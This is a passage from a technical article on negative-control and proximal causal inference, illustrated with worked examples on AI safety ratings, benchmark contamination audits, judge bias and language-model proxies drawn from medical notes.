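More controls help if they agree, but averaging controls that disagree can produce an overall null that hides real bias. Bots and colleagues therefore mention the option of ranking controls by credibility before seeing any results. Martijn Schuemie and colleagues instead use dozens of controls, with 37 and 67 control exposures in their two original examples. They treat the control estimates as draws from a distribution of bias, then check whether the main estimate would be unusual under that distribution. The controls, taken together, must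 still have the same kinds of bias as the main comparison.

### Why one control outcome cannot correct the estimate

It is tempting to subtract the association between A and W from the main estimate and call the remainder the effect. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen give an example that shows why this can fail. With U, ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ all independent and standard normal, let

A = α₂U + σ₂ε₁, W = α₁U + σ₁ε₂, Y = βA + α₃U + σ₃ε₃.

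The analyst sees only A, Y and W. These are jointly normal with mean zero, so their covariance matrix contains everything the data can ever reveal. Suppose it is

| | A | Y | W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Y | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| W | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Two quite different sets of parameters produce exactly this matrix:

| β | α₁ | α₂ | α₃ | σ₁² | σ₂² | σ₃² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
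| +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| −1 | √(3/5) | √(5/3) | √15 | 7/5 | 1/3 | 2 |

The covariance of A and Y, for instance, is βVar(A) + α₂α₃, which is 2 + 1 = 3 with the first set and −2 + 5 = 3 with the second. An analyst could not determine from any amount of data whether the treatment raises or lowers the outcome.

A regression of Y on A gives 3/2 = 1.5, and a regression of W on A gives 1/2 = 0.5. The check therefore finds the same association whether the bias in the main estimate is 0.5 (when β = 1) or 2.5 (when β = −1). What the data leave open is the ratio α₃/α₁, which measures how strongly U affects Y compared with W. If the analyst knew it, the effect would follow from

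β = 1.5 − 0.5 × (α₃/α₁).

The ratio is 1 in the first case and 5 in the second. Any ratio from 1/3 to 9 can produce the same covariance matrix, so any effect from about +1.33 down to −3 fits the data perfectly.

Methods that correct an estimate with a single control outcome rely on an assumption that determines this ratio. The difference-in-differences method assumes that U biases both associations equally. A linear version of it subtracts 0.5 from 1.5 and gives +1. The control outcome calibration approach assumes that W is independent of A given the value Y would have had without treatment, and here it gives −3. Adjusting for W as though it were U gives +1.33. All three estimates come from the same data, and each is correct if its assumption holds. Penning de Vries and Groenwold point out that equal bias is especially doubtful when W and Y have different scales, for example when one is a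 yes-or-no verdict and the other is a score. Two controls are used because a control exposure can provide the ratio from data.

### Controls for simulated users and AI judges

AI researchers have begun to use single negative controls, though mostly for problems other than confounded safety ratings. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses them to check experiments on simulated people. A developer might tell a language model to play a 30-year-old man, have this character talk to each of two health-coaching agents, and compare how satisfied he says he is. The model fills in the character's unstated traits from the whole conversation, so the two agents may end up talking to different users, even though the setup looks like a randomized experiment in which both meet the same one. For example, a coach who talks technically may turn the character into a serious athlete.

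To detect this, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated users about traits that a conversation couldn't change in a real person, such as race. They measure the difference between conditions by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in the probability of each answer. If 50% of simulated users report having a degree after talking to one agent and 70% after talking to the other, the distance is 0.2. They found such shifts in several major model families. They caution that random variation alone makes the distance positive in a finite sample, and that traits only weakly related to the hidden ones will make the bias look smaller than it is. Specifying more traits in advance reduced the bias when they were relevant to the experiment. Less relevant traits helped inconsistently and sometimes made the bias worse.

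Other checks show AI judges differences that should not matter. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) attaches irrelevant labels to two answers from the same model. With a baseline prompt, the labels moved verdicts toward the favored answer by 0.42 for the judges Gemma and Zephyr and by 0.49 for Mistral. This is direct bias rather than confounding, because the experimenter chose the labels. Since the labels affect verdicts, an analyst can't use a label as a control exposure if the judge can see it.

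*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) gives judges pairs of identical answers, which they should call ties. A judge that called every pair a tie would pass that test, so the study adds pairs in which one answer is better by a known amount, from one to five steps.

### Auditing a benchmark for leaked questions

In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) ask whether models score well on a public benchmark because they saw its questions in training. They reword each public question in two ways, keeping the facts and answer the same, and subtract a model's average accuracy on the rewordings from its accuracy on the public wording. The difference, Δ, combines τ, which comes from having seen the question, and b, which arises because rewording can make a question harder or easier for any model.

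The negative control is a private bank of questions that nobody has ever published, reworded in the same way. No model can have seen them, so the bank's gap, b_C, comes from the rewording alone. Opoku and Banahene assume that b and b_C differ by no more than a chosen amount ρ. If Δ lies between L_Δ and U_Δ, and b_C lies between L_C and U_C, then τ lies between

L_Δ − U_C − ρ and U_Δ − L_C + ρ.

Choosing ρ expresses the untestable assumption of shared bias as a number. Readers who doubt that the bank resembles the benchmark can raise ρ and check whether the conclusion still holds.

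They audited five open models on 200 arithmetic questions from GSM8K and 200 science questions from ARC-Challenge. They would claim a leak only if the intervals for both Δ and τ excluded zero, with ρ set at 2 percentage points. No model met this rule on either benchmark. But in simulations the rule detected a real ten-point advantage in only 5% of GSM8K audits and 11% of ARC audits, partly because the private banks had just 60 and 40 questions.

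They found a more serious limit by leaking questions on purpose. They trained four small models on the public wording of 100 GSM8K questions, repeated the training with four random seeds, and compared the results with 100 questions they had not leaked. On average, leaking a question raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on rewordings the model had never seen. An audit that subtracts the second gain from the first detects only about 6 points. It misses an estimated 76% of the effect, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%. A share above 100% means that accuracy rose more on the rewordings than on the leaked wording, as it did for StableLM-2-1.6B (21 points against 18).

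The audit in effect treats accuracy on the rewordings as an outcome that the leak should not affect, but the leak affects it strongly. Testing on the private bank can't reveal this, because the bank contains no leaked questions. The problem was even worse on ARC, where the rewordings changed the question but left the answer options unchanged. After a planted leak in one model, accuracy rose by 49 points on the original questions and 51 on the reworded ones, so the audit did not detect the leak.

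### Testing whether a score predicts the wrong thing

A negative control can also test whether a predictive algorithm has discriminant validity, meaning that it doesn't capture something it was not meant to measure. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, uses an "impermissible" outcome, such as race, as the negative control. The algorithm should predict its intended outcomes better than it predicts the impermissible one.

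For each outcome, Coston uses separate data to fit a curve that converts the algorithm's score into a probability. Coston then computes the prediction error (log loss) for each person and outcome, and ranks the outcomes within each person from best predicted to worst. The null hypothesis is that the impermissible outcome is no harder to predict than the others. Rejecting it supports discriminant validity, but failing to reject it is inconclusive because the sample may be too small.

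Coston trained a model to predict law students' first-year grades from test scores and college grades, and compared how well it predicted race and gender with how well it predicted three measures of success: first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of people and the best-predicted for only 2.4%. It failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91%.

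The result for race is weaker than it looks, because 93% of the people in the data were white. A score with no information would give everyone a 93% predicted chance of being white and a 50% predicted chance of above-median first-year grades. The log loss would then be 0.07 for each white student's race and 0.69 for each student's first-year grades. Race would have the lower log loss for 93% of people, even though the score contained no information about it. Coston fits the curves partly to remove the effect of base rates, but log loss still depends on them.

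A statistic that doesn't depend on base rates supports the concern about the original model. The chance that the model's score was higher for a random white student than for a random nonwhite one was 0.89, while the corresponding figures for the three measures of success ranged from 0.63 to 0.76. The evidence is much weaker for a version that Coston trained to hide race. That version also failed the test, but its score had a correlation of only 0.10 with race, lower than its correlation with any measure of success.

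Coston also tested COMPAS, a risk score used in American criminal courts, with re-arrest within two years as the intended outcome. The test did not establish discriminant validity for being under 25 (p ≈ 1) or for race (p = 0.0255, just above the threshold of 0.025 after correction for testing two hypotheses). Even if COMPAS had clearly passed, the result would not have shown that re-arrest is a good measure of crime.

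A developer could apply the same test to an evaluator's safety score, using expert judgments of harm as the intended outcome and whether a response contains a disclaimer as the impermissible one. The two outcomes should be about equally common in the test data, so that a difference in base rates doesn't determine the result. If the score predicted disclaimers as well as it predicted harm, the developer would have reason to doubt the score's validity, but still wouldn't know whether the estimated effect of adding disclaimers was confounded.

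## How two negative controls identify a causal effect

In the example with normally distributed variables, the data on A, Y and W fitted an effect of +1 and an effect of −1 equally well, because they did not determine the ratio of U's effect on Y to its effect on W. Data on a control exposure, Z, can determine it. Suppose Z has a covariance of 1 with A and 2 with Y. These values are compatible with either effect, but the covariance of Z and W must be 1 if the effect is +1 and 0.6 if it is −1. The analyst can therefore tell the two cases apart by measuring that covariance.

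This works because, at a fixed value of A, Z is associated with Y and W only through U. Suppose the analyst regresses both Y and W on A and Z. As before, β is the effect of the treatment, and γ and λ are the effects of U on Y and on W. Let δ and η be the amounts by which U rises with A and with Z when the other stays fixed. In large samples the coefficients approach these values:

| Regression | Coefficient on A | Coefficient on Z |
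| --- | --- | --- |
| Y on A and Z | β + γδ | γη |
| W on A and Z | λδ | λη |

Dividing the two coefficients on Z gives γ/λ, the missing ratio. Multiplying λδ by that ratio gives the bias, γδ, so

β = (A's coefficient for Y) − (A's coefficient for W) × (Z's coefficient for Y) / (Z's coefficient for W).

*A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* explains that W identifies the bias "up to a scale" and Z recovers the scale.

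Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen apply the formula to published figures on smoking in pregnancy. Y is birth weight, W is the child's body mass index (BMI) at age seven, and Z is the father's smoking. The mother's smoking was associated with a birth weight 150 g lower and a BMI 0.15 kg/m² higher. The father's smoking was associated with a birth weight 10 g lower and a BMI 0.11 kg/m² higher. Dividing −10 by 0.11 gives about −91 g per unit of BMI, so the corrected effect of the mother's smoking is −150 + 91 × 0.15, or about −136 g.

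BMI is a questionable control outcome because smoking in pregnancy might affect it. If smoking changes BMI by c, the effect on birth weight becomes −136 − 91c. Smoking would have to lower BMI by about 1.5 kg/m² for this effect to be zero, which Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen consider implausible.

### The assumptions

The regression formula requires U to act on Y and W along straight lines. The general result doesn't. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen's version rests on five assumptions, which must hold among units with the same measured covariates, X:

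- Nothing else confounds the treatment once U is known: Y(a) ⟂ A | U. Among requests that signal their hazard equally plainly, the amount of warning in the response is as good as random.
- The control outcome is related to U, but has no further link to the treatment: W ⟂ A | U. Nothing except hazard may affect both the warnings and the reference model's score.
- The control exposure has no further link to either outcome once U and A are known: Z ⟂ Y | (U, A) and Z ⟂ W | (U, A). If we knew a request's hazard and the warnings in the response, the filter's score would not help us predict either rating.
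- A bridge function exists. This is a function b for which E[Y | U, A = a] = E[b(W, a) | U, A = a] at every value of U and a. In the company's case, some rescaling of the reference score must respond to hazard, on average, exactly as the rating does.
- W varies richly enough with Z, a condition known as completeness. Formally, if a function g satisfies E[g(W) | Z, A = a] = 0 at every value of Z, then g(W) must itself be zero.

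In the linear model, the bridge is βa + (γ/λ)W plus a constant. If warnings help more when a request is hazardous, the bridge also needs a term for the product of A and W.

*Doubly Robust Proxy Causal Learning with Neural Mean Embeddings* (2026) points out that the ordinary conditions of causal inference still apply. These include overlap, which must now hold at every level of U, and no interference between units. Interference would occur if the company's raters judged a response more harshly because they had just read ten heavily caveated ones.

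These assumptions do not fix the direction of every arrow. According to *Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification* (2025), either control may be a cause of U instead of an effect, and the treatment may affect Z. So a filter would not break the assumptions just by also counting the warnings in each response.

Medical records often contain suitable pairs. In a study of whether flu vaccination keeps people out of hospital, health awareness is a likely unmeasured confounder. Schott (2026), in *Identifying Interventional Joint Distributions via Extended Bridge Functions*, suggests traumatic injuries as W and cancer screenings as Z. Health-conscious people should have fewer injuries and more screenings, but a flu shot doesn't prevent injuries and a screening doesn't prevent flu.

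### Deriving the result

The target is E[Y(a)], the average outcome if every unit received treatment a. Averaging over U gives

E[Y(a)] = E{ E[Y | U, A = a] }, because nothing else confounds the treatment once U is known;

= E{ E[b(W, a) | U, A = a] }, by the definition of the bridge;

= E{ E[b(W, a) | U] }, because W is independent of A given U;

= E[b(W, a)].

U no longer appears. If we knew the bridge, we could apply it to the value of W for every unit in the data, including units that received some other treatment, and take the average. But the equation that defines the bridge contains U, so we can't solve it directly.

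Z provides an equation that we can solve. Among units with treatment a and a given value of Z,

E[Y | Z, A = a] = E{ E[Y | U, A = a] | Z, A = a }, because Z is independent of Y given U and A;

= E{ E[b(W, a) | U, A = a] | Z, A = a }, by the definition of the bridge;

= E[b(W, a) | Z, A = a], because Z is independent of W given U and A.

Both ends of this chain involve only observed variables. The left side is the average outcome in each group defined by Z, and the right side is the average of an unknown function of W in the same group. The analyst looks for the function that makes the two sides equal in every group. Completeness guarantees that only one function does, because the difference between two such functions would average zero at every value of Z and would therefore have to be zero.

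### A binary example

Suppose the invented company records everything as yes or no. Let U = 1 if a request gives no sign of hazard and Z = 1 if the filter reports low risk. Let Y = 1 if raters marked the assistant's response safe and W = 1 if they marked the reference answer safe. We start with responses that contain no warnings.

Half of all requests have U = 1. Raters pass the reference answer for 80% of those requests and 20% of the others. When the assistant's response has no warnings, they pass it for 90% of requests with U = 1 and 30% of the others. If the assistant never gave warnings, its pass rate would therefore be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%. The company can't do this calculation, because it didn't record U.

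Among the responses that actually went out without warnings, 90% had a low-risk score from the filter. U = 1 for 75% of these, and for 25% of those with a high-risk score. The log then looks like this:

| Filter's score | Share of responses without warnings | Assistant's response passed | Reference answer passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low risk (Z = 1) | 90% | 75% | 65% |
| High risk (Z = 0) | 10% | 45% | 35% |

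The crude pass rate is 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 45% = 72%, which is 12 points too high, because responses without warnings mostly answer harmless-looking requests.

To find the bridge, let b₁ be its value when W = 1 and b₀ its value when W = 0. The two rows of the table give two equations:

0.65b₁ + 0.35b₀ = 0.75

0.35b₁ + 0.65b₀ = 0.45

The solution is b₁ = 1.1 and b₀ = 0.1, so the bridge is 0.1 + W. Raters pass 50% of reference answers across the whole log, so the corrected mean is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, which is correct.

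Only the bridge's average has a causal meaning. Its individual values are not predictions of Y for requests with a given W, since no response can have a 110% chance of passing. *Decision-Aware Proximal Bridge Learning for Optimal Treatment Selection* (2026) also makes this distinction. The bridge has to go above 100% because W is a noisy measure of U. Reference pass rates differ by 60 points between the two kinds of request, and the bridge must turn that into the 60-point difference in the assistant's pass rates.

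The same correction can be calculated without a bridge. For requests that drew no warnings, the reference answer passed 0.9 × 65% + 0.1 × 35% = 62% of the time, 12 points above its overall rate. This excess in W is the pattern, or shape, of the confounding. The scale comes from Z. Going from a high-risk to a low-risk score raises both pass rates by 30 points, so a one-point change in W corresponds to a one-point change in Y. The 12-point excess in W therefore implies a 12-point bias in Y, which makes the corrected pass rate 72 − 12 = 60%.

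An effect requires the same calculation for responses with warnings. Suppose these make up half the log, and half of them have a low-risk score:

| Filter's score | Share of responses with warnings | Assistant's response passed | Reference answer passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low risk (Z = 1) | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| High risk (Z = 0) | 50% | 41% | 26% |

The bridge is now 0.15 + W and the corrected mean is 65%, so warnings raise the pass rate by 5 points. In the crude comparison, 53% against 72%, they appear to lower it by 19 points. Adjusting for the filter's score as an ordinary covariate still gives a drop of about 8 points. *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues, 2020) notes that adding W, or both W and Z, to an ordinary regression generally leaves some bias.

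They also give a formula for the binary bridge. With the signs that the equations above require, it is

b(w, a) = E[Y | Z = z, A = a] + g × (w − P(W = 1 | Z = z, A = a)),

where g is the difference in average Y between the two values of Z, divided by the difference in average W. Both values of z give the same bridge. Their 2020 text prints a minus sign before g, which would give 1.4 − W from the first row of the log and 0.8 − W from the second.

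### The matrix form and the rank condition

Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, solved the problem for U, W and Z with k categories each. Let P(W | Z, a) be the k × k matrix whose columns give the distribution of W in each Z group. Let P(y | Z, a) be the row of probabilities that Y = y in those groups, and let P(W) be the column of overall probabilities of W. Then

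P(Y(a) = y) = P(y | Z, a) × P(W | Z, a)⁻¹ × P(W).

For responses without warnings, the product of the last two factors is a column of two weights, 0.5 and 0.5. The weighted sum of the pass rates is then 0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 45% = 60%.

Mixing the filter groups with these weights gives W the same distribution as in the whole log. The actual mix was 90% low-risk and 10% high-risk, and reference answers passed 62% of the time. An equal mix lowers that pass rate to 50% and the unobserved share of harmless-looking requests from 70% to 50%. This works because P(W | Z, a) = P(W | U) × P(U | Z, a). If P(W | U) is invertible, a mix of Z groups that gives W its overall distribution must do the same for U.

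We can therefore solve the problem with weights that depend on Z instead of a function of W. Cui, Pu and colleagues (2020) developed this method, which uses a "treatment bridge", in *Semiparametric proximal causal inference*. Here the treatment bridge counts each response without warnings about 1.1 times if the filter reported low risk and 10 times if it reported high risk.

The matrix formula requires P(W | Z, a) to be invertible for every a, which is called the rank condition. When each variable has k categories, this condition holds exactly when P(W | U) and P(U | Z, a) are both invertible, so each control must be informative about all k categories of U. For binary variables, the condition only requires W and Z to be associated at each level of the treatment. That association is 30 points for responses without warnings and 24 points for responses with them.

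Manabu Kuroki and Judea Pearl had earlier used two proxies as well, but they first recovered P(W | U), the accuracy of W as a measure of U. The method of Miao and colleagues doesn't require P(W | U). The same log could have come from a different hidden trait, for which reference answers pass 75% and 25% of the time and the assistant's unwarned responses pass 85% and 35% of the time, and the corrected mean would still be 60%. The company can therefore identify the effect of warnings without learning what the confounder is or how strongly it acts.

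### When the confounder has more levels than the controls

Hazard usually has more than two levels. Suppose requests are harmless, ambiguous or plainly hazardous, with reference pass rates of 80%, 50% and 20%. If W is binary, the bridge has only two values, so its average at each level of U is a linear function of the reference pass rate. If the assistant's pass rates are 90%, 60% and 30%, 0.1 + W is still a valid bridge. If they are 90%, 30% and 30%, no bridge exists, because no linear function of the reference pass rates gives all three values.

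This is why the standard results require Z and W to have at least as many categories as U. Miao and colleagues write that the effect is generally not identifiable otherwise. Shi, Miao and colleagues (2018), in *Multiply Robust Causal Inference with Double Negative Control Adjustment*, recommend controls with many levels, or composites of several controls. Having more levels than U does not harm identification. Suppose raters split "safe" reference answers evenly into "safe" and "very safe" regardless of hazard. The bridge could then assign 1.1 to both labels, or 0.2 to one and 2.0 to the other. Infinitely many solutions exist, but all give a corrected mean of 60%.

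However, more levels are not always available, and each added control must also satisfy the independence assumptions. Researchers have relaxed the requirement in several ways.

Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen assume directly that a bridge exists, and then require completeness only for W and Z, not for U. These assumptions cover the case with pass rates of 90%, 60% and 30%, where binary controls are enough even though hazard has three levels. But an analyst then has to defend the existence of a bridge without being able to observe the points it must fit.

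*On Proximal Causal Learning with Many Hidden Confounders* (Vlassis, Hebda and colleagues, 2020) shows that the matrix formula also holds in some models with extra hidden variables, which may have any number of levels. One such model would apply if slang, tone and topic all affected how many warnings the assistant gives, but affected both ratings only by changing whether a request seems hazardous. In simulations of two models with extra confounders, ordinary regression missed the true effect by 10% and 11%, while the formula was within 0.2%.

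Miao and colleagues also derive a test of whether the treatment has any effect, for analysts who don't need a point estimate. It still needs as many categories in W as in U, but Z can have fewer if the treatment has enough levels to compensate. The test checks whether the same bridge fits responses with and without warnings, as it would if warnings had no effect. In the binary log the two bridges are 0.1 + W and 0.15 + W, so warnings must have an effect.

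Ghassami, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables*, calculate bounds without completeness, and even without Z, by assuming a bridge that is never negative. For the invented log, the bounds from W alone put the pass rate between 58% and 86% if the assistant never gave warnings, and between 43% and 70% if it always did. The effect of warnings could then be anything from −43 to +12 points. Penning de Vries and Groenwold argue that in some studies a wide range under weak assumptions may be more useful than an exact answer under strong ones. In this log, though, the range without Z doesn't even show whether warnings raise or lower the pass rate.

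If U, W and Z are continuous, the sum over categories becomes an integral, and there is no matrix to invert. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) distinguishes four conditions: that a bridge exists, that its average is the causal mean, that it is unique, and that it can be estimated stably. The first three don't guarantee the fourth. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues warn that a small error in the estimated average of Y can produce a large error in the bridge, so practical estimators have to restrict its shape.

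### How a control exposure differs from an instrumental variable

The control exposure resembles an instrumental variable, a much older tool for dealing with unmeasured confounding. Like the control exposure, an instrument must not affect the outcome except through the treatment, but it must also be associated with the treatment and independent of U. Even then, estimating an average effect requires another assumption, such as that the effect is the same for everyone.

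A control exposure doesn't need either of those two conditions. It can be related to the treatment only through U, and it is useful because it is associated with U. The company's filter score would be a terrible instrument because it is designed to track hazard. Using such a variable as an instrument can give badly wrong answers. In the normal example at the start of this section, the instrumental variable estimate is Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, A) = 2, whether the true effect is +1 or −1.

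A valid instrument can serve as a control exposure even though it is independent of U. Suppose the company randomly turned on an instruction to add warnings. The instruction would be unrelated to hazard across all requests. But if a response had many warnings without the instruction, the request was probably hazardous. The instruction and the hazard are therefore associated among responses with the same amount of warning.

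Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen show that combining the two ideas gives some protection. For a linear effect, their estimator with a linear bridge is

β = [Cov(A, W) Cov(Z, Y) − Cov(A, Y) Cov(Z, W)] / [Cov(A, W) Cov(Z, A) − Var(A) Cov(Z, W)].

If Z is a valid instrument, it is unrelated to W, so Cov(Z, W) = 0 and the formula reduces to the usual instrumental variable estimate. That estimate is correct even if the bridge is wrong, and the formula also gives the correct answer when Z is related to U, provided the bridge is right. An analyst with a doubtful instrument could therefore add a control outcome to correct for bias. *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* gives the example of a doctor's prescribing habits, which researchers often use as an instrument even though sicker patients may choose particular doctors.

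### Which assumptions data can contradict

The three independence assumptions all refer to U, so no test of the observed variables can confirm them. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues concede this but argue that analysts will find these assumptions easier to reason about than the claim that every confounder has been measured. That seems right for the company, which can look at the rating screen to check whether raters see the filter's score. It has no comparable way to check that its topic labels capture everything relevant about a request.

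When the variables have only a few categories, an analyst can test the version of completeness that involves only W, Z and A by estimating P(W | Z, a) and checking whether it is safely invertible. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen call this version verifiable. Ghassami and colleagues say that completeness is not testable, which is right for continuous variables. As Cui and colleagues explain, any continuous distribution that satisfies completeness has others arbitrarily close to it that don't, so no finite sample can separate them. The version that involves U can't be tested in either case, because U is unmeasured.

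When Z has more levels than the bridge needs, the data can show that at least one assumption is false. Suppose the filter also reported medium risk, and reference answers in that group passed 50% of the time when the response had no warnings. The bridge 0.1 + W then predicts that the assistant's responses pass 60% of the time. If the log showed 70% in a large sample, at least one assumption would be false, but the company wouldn't know which. This check is impossible with only two filter levels, because a straight line fits any two points. A corrected pass rate above 100% would also contradict the assumptions, unless sampling error explained it.

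Passing these checks doesn't show which variable should play which role. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* calls different assignments competing causal hypotheses, "not a license to permute columns until an attractive answer appears". In the invented log, suppose W and Y have no common cause besides U. Swapping the two controls still gives a solvable pair of equations for each treatment and corrected pass rates between 0% and 100%. But the estimated effect of warnings rises from 5 points to 62, because the filter's score is linked to warnings in ways that hazard doesn't explain.

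## Finding valid proxies in a training pipeline

An analyst has to choose W and Z from knowledge of how the data arose, which is often the hardest part. Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024), in *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*, call the difficulty of finding two suitable proxies the primary criticism of the method. A developer has an advantage over a doctor searching medical records, having built the pipeline and being able to look up what each component receives. But many of those components are language models trained on similar text, and such models tend to make the same mistakes.

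### Candidates and how they fail

The table lists variables that a developer might already have or could easily collect, and gives what each would need to be a valid proxy under the conditions in the previous section. It does not describe reported practice. In the last two rows, the unit is a batch of responses.

| Candidate | Side | Assumption it needs | One way it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
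| Reference model's score on the same request | W | Only hazard affects both this score and the warnings in the logged response | The reference model is an old version of the assistant and adds warnings to the same harmless requests |
| Text written before the response, such as earlier messages | W or Z | The text reflects hazard, but the assistant doesn't act on it (for W) or the raters don't see it (for Z) | Raters read the whole conversation before they score the last response |
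| Input filter's score | Z | Raters never see the score, and it changes nothing in the response except the warnings | A high score sends the request to another model, which gives vaguer answers |
| Data source or vendor | Z | Sources differ in how hazardous their requests are, but not in how raters score responses | Each vendor hires its own raters and writes its own guidelines |
| Annotator assignment | Z | Assignment depends on hazard, but the person assigned has no influence on the rating | The person assigned gives the rating, and some people are stricter than others |
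| Ratings of an earlier batch | W | The confounder persists between batches, and nothing else links those ratings to today's warnings | A setting that raised warnings in the earlier batch is still on |
| Warnings in a later batch | Z | Later warnings reflect the confounder and don't depend on today's ratings | The company reads today's ratings and adjusts the assistant |

Annotator assignment is the weakest candidate. If the company assigns raters at random, the assignment carries no information about hazard. If it sends hazardous requests to senior raters, the assignment does carry that information, but senior raters may also be stricter, which would affect the ratings directly. Assignment could work as a proxy only where the person assigned does something other than rate, such as sorting requests into queues that the raters can't see.

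Data source has a similar weakness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that prompt type and the rater's objective are perfectly correlated in the original HH-RLHF dataset. The subset a prompt came from would be a good indicator of its hazard, but it would also show whether the rater was judging helpfulness or harmlessness, which directly affects the rater's choice.

### A closer look at the running example

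A high filter score might also make the assistant leave out quantities. If raters like this omission, which isn't part of A, the score affects the rating by a second route and isn't a valid Z. The company could check for this by replaying a sample of requests with the score overwritten and comparing the full responses, not just the warnings.

If other things change too, the company has two options. It could redefine the treatment as the assistant's whole cautious mode, including the omissions, but that would answer a different question. Or it could move the live filter's score into X and take Z from a second, silent filter that has no influence on the assistant. The company has to hold the live score fixed because the two filters may make the same mistakes. Otherwise the silent score would still predict the live filter's effect on the response.

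W can also fail as a proxy. Suppose the assistant adds warnings whenever a request contains the word "kill", even in a question about ending a computer process. If the reference model is an earlier version that does the same, and raters like warnings, its answers to those questions will score higher. Warnings and reference scores would then be associated among equally harmless requests, and the method would treat that association as confounding by hazard.

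A reference model from another developer may not share the habit. Instead of using a reference model, the company could also have raters judge the same canned refusal for every request, so that the score can't depend on any model's quirks. But raters who consider only safety might pass every refusal, which would leave W with no variation, so they would have to judge whether refusing was appropriate.

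None of these repairs removes the link that the request itself creates, because the filter and the reference model both read it. If a photographer asks how best to shoot a crowd, the filter may report high risk and the reference model may answer as though the question were about weapons, which lowers its rating. W and Z then share an error unrelated to the real hazard.

### Making proxies from text with language models

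Chen and colleagues faced this problem with medical records and developed the closest existing method. Their motivating question is whether drugs that break up clots work better after a stroke than drugs that thin the blood. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, may influence both the doctor's choice and the patient's recovery. It is missing from the tabular part of the records, but the records also include notes by doctors and nurses. The researchers give one note to a language model and ask whether the patient is likely to have the condition, then ask a second model the same question about a different note. The two yes-or-no answers become Z and W. They are called zero-shot predictions because neither model sees any labeled examples.

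They derive this design from four pitfalls:

- Treating a prediction as the truth. Adjusting for one model's answer as though it were U leaves bias unless the answer is right for every patient.
- Using text from after the treatment. A discharge summary describes the treatment and its results, so proxies from it depend on A and Y. One of the two texts may in fact come from after the treatment, but Chen and colleagues recommend using only earlier text because that rule is simpler to follow.
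- Taking both proxies from one text. Any accident of wording can push both answers the same way, so W and Z remain associated even among patients with the same true condition.
- Using one model for both texts. In theory this is harmless if the texts are independent given U and the covariates. In practice it did damage.

No test can confirm that W and Z are independent given U, so Chen and colleagues propose a rougher check based on the odds ratio between them. This is the odds that W = 1 when Z = 1, divided by the odds that W = 1 when Z = 0, with the measured covariates held fixed. If both proxies carry information about U, the ratio should be above 1. If it is very high, the proxies probably share something besides U. The analyst chooses an upper limit and proceeds only if the whole 95% interval for the ratio lies between 1 and that limit. Chen and colleagues used a limit of 2 throughout.

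They first tried the method on synthetic data with a true effect of 1.3:

| Source of the proxies | Odds-ratio interval | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate texts, one model | 1.35 to 1.42 | 1.304 | 1.209 to 1.394 |
| Separate texts, two models | 1.82 to 1.94 | 1.343 | 1.273 to 1.425 |
| One shared text, one model | about 10¹⁶ | 1.430 | 1.405 to 1.495 |
| One shared text, two models | 7.9 to 8.41 | 1.407 | 1.376 to 1.479 |

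With one shared text, neither interval contains the true effect, and the check correctly rejects both pairs. In the third row, one model reads one text and gives the same answer twice, so W and Z are identical and the method reduces to adjusting for a single imperfect prediction. This was an easy test, though, because the "texts" were sets of four numbers and one of the two classifiers had learned from the true values of U.

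The second test used real notes, diagnoses, ages and genders from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients. Chen and colleagues simulated the treatment and the outcome so that the true effect was again 1.3, and hid one diagnosis at a time to serve as U. The models were FLAN-T5 XXL and OLMo-7B-Instruct, both small and old by current standards. Analysts normally can't calculate the odds ratio between the proxies among patients with the same diagnosis, which should be 1, but Chen and colleagues could because they had the true diagnosis.

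| Hidden diagnosis and notes | FLAN for both | FLAN and OLMo | Check with two models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coronary atherosclerosis; echocardiogram and radiology | 1.63 | 1.09 | Passed (1.372 to 1.995) |
| Heart failure; echocardiogram and nursing | 2.07 | 1.16 | Passed (1.152 to 1.376) |
| Coronary atherosclerosis; radiology and nursing | 2.35 | 1.33 | Failed (2.050 to 2.663) |

Using two models brought the ratio much closer to 1 in all three cases and reduced the bias in the estimated effect. Chen and colleagues suspect that FLAN relied on what it had learned in training and gave similar answers regardless of what was in the note, in which case using two notes would not provide independent evidence.

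In the third case, some patients had lung cancer, which affected both notes but was not among the covariates. Proxies for high blood pressure also failed the check, probably because they were right only 49% and 52% of the time, which is worse than always guessing the more common answer. The two pairs that passed gave estimates with little bias, and their intervals covered the true effect.

These two successes are encouraging but few, and one of them passed with an upper end of 1.995 against a limit of 2. The limit also doesn't carry over to other data. In the binary log from the previous section, every assumption holds by construction, yet the odds ratio between the filter's score and the reference verdict is about 3.9, so the check would reject a valid pair. More generally, suppose half of all requests have a hidden trait and two valid proxies each detect it with the same accuracy. The odds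 ratio exceeds 2 once that accuracy is above about 71%, and it reaches 4.5 at 80%. Chen and colleagues leave the limit to the analyst, who should base it on how accurate the proxies are expected to be.

A bad pair can also pass the check. Two models that barely detect hazard but both respond to rude wording could easily have an odds ratio of 1.5.

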